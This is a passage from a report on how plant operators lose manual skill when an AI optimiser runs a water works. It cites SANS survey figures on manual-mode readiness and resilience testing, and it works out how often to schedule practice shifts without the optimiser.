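Operators can lose manual skill while the AI works well. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students whose aid carried out the repairs got worse at stabilising the system by hand, while those who did the repairs themselves improved. The effect was small, but it appeared within a day, and the researchers think it may be stronger over months or years of real work. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace staff too, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time. If the works cut its night shift because the optimiser ran well, it would lose the people who were supposed to supervise the optimiser.

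What staff need to practise depends on how much of the control system they have lost.

| What the works loses | What still runs | What staff must do |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser | The PLC and the operators' screens | Choose a setpoint that suits the weather |
| The optimiser and central control | The PLC, at its last setpoint | Read instruments and change settings at the equipment |
| The PLC as well | The pump, under hand control | Test the water and set the pump speed themselves |

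SANS asked 696 practitioners in its general 2026 survey whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised control. According to Help Net Security, 15% said they could, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know.

The survey question was about losing central control in general, not about losing AI. A plant that loses only its AI optimiser still has its controllers and screens, so more than 15% of plants could probably run without their AI for two days. But an operator who hasn't chosen a chlorine setpoint for a year may choose badly even with the screens, and the survey didn't measure that. A plant can also lose both central control and AI at once, for example if the optimiser runs in the cloud and staff disconnect the plant network during an attack.

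Security leaders were more confident than the practitioners. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if the company's IT systems were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Yet they said only 58% of their tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency, required plant managers and frontline staff to take part. SANS warns that it surveyed fewer leaders than practitioners, and the two groups answered different questions, so the comparison of their confidence is only rough.

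*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans every year, although SANS recommends testing at least annually with the operators who would run the plant by hand. Of the organisations that test annually and fully include industrial systems in their recovery plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and well-run plants may simply be more likely to test.

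A discussion exercise can settle who makes the decisions, but operators need shifts without the optimiser to stay practised at setting the chlorine dose. If the works has five crews and each runs one such shift a month, the optimiser is off for five of about 91 shifts a month, or 5.5% of the time. If it normally saves 10% of the chlorine, the practice shifts reduce that saving to about 9.5%. Some of them should fall on hot days, with an engineer on hand, because operators are most likely to have to overrule the optimiser then.
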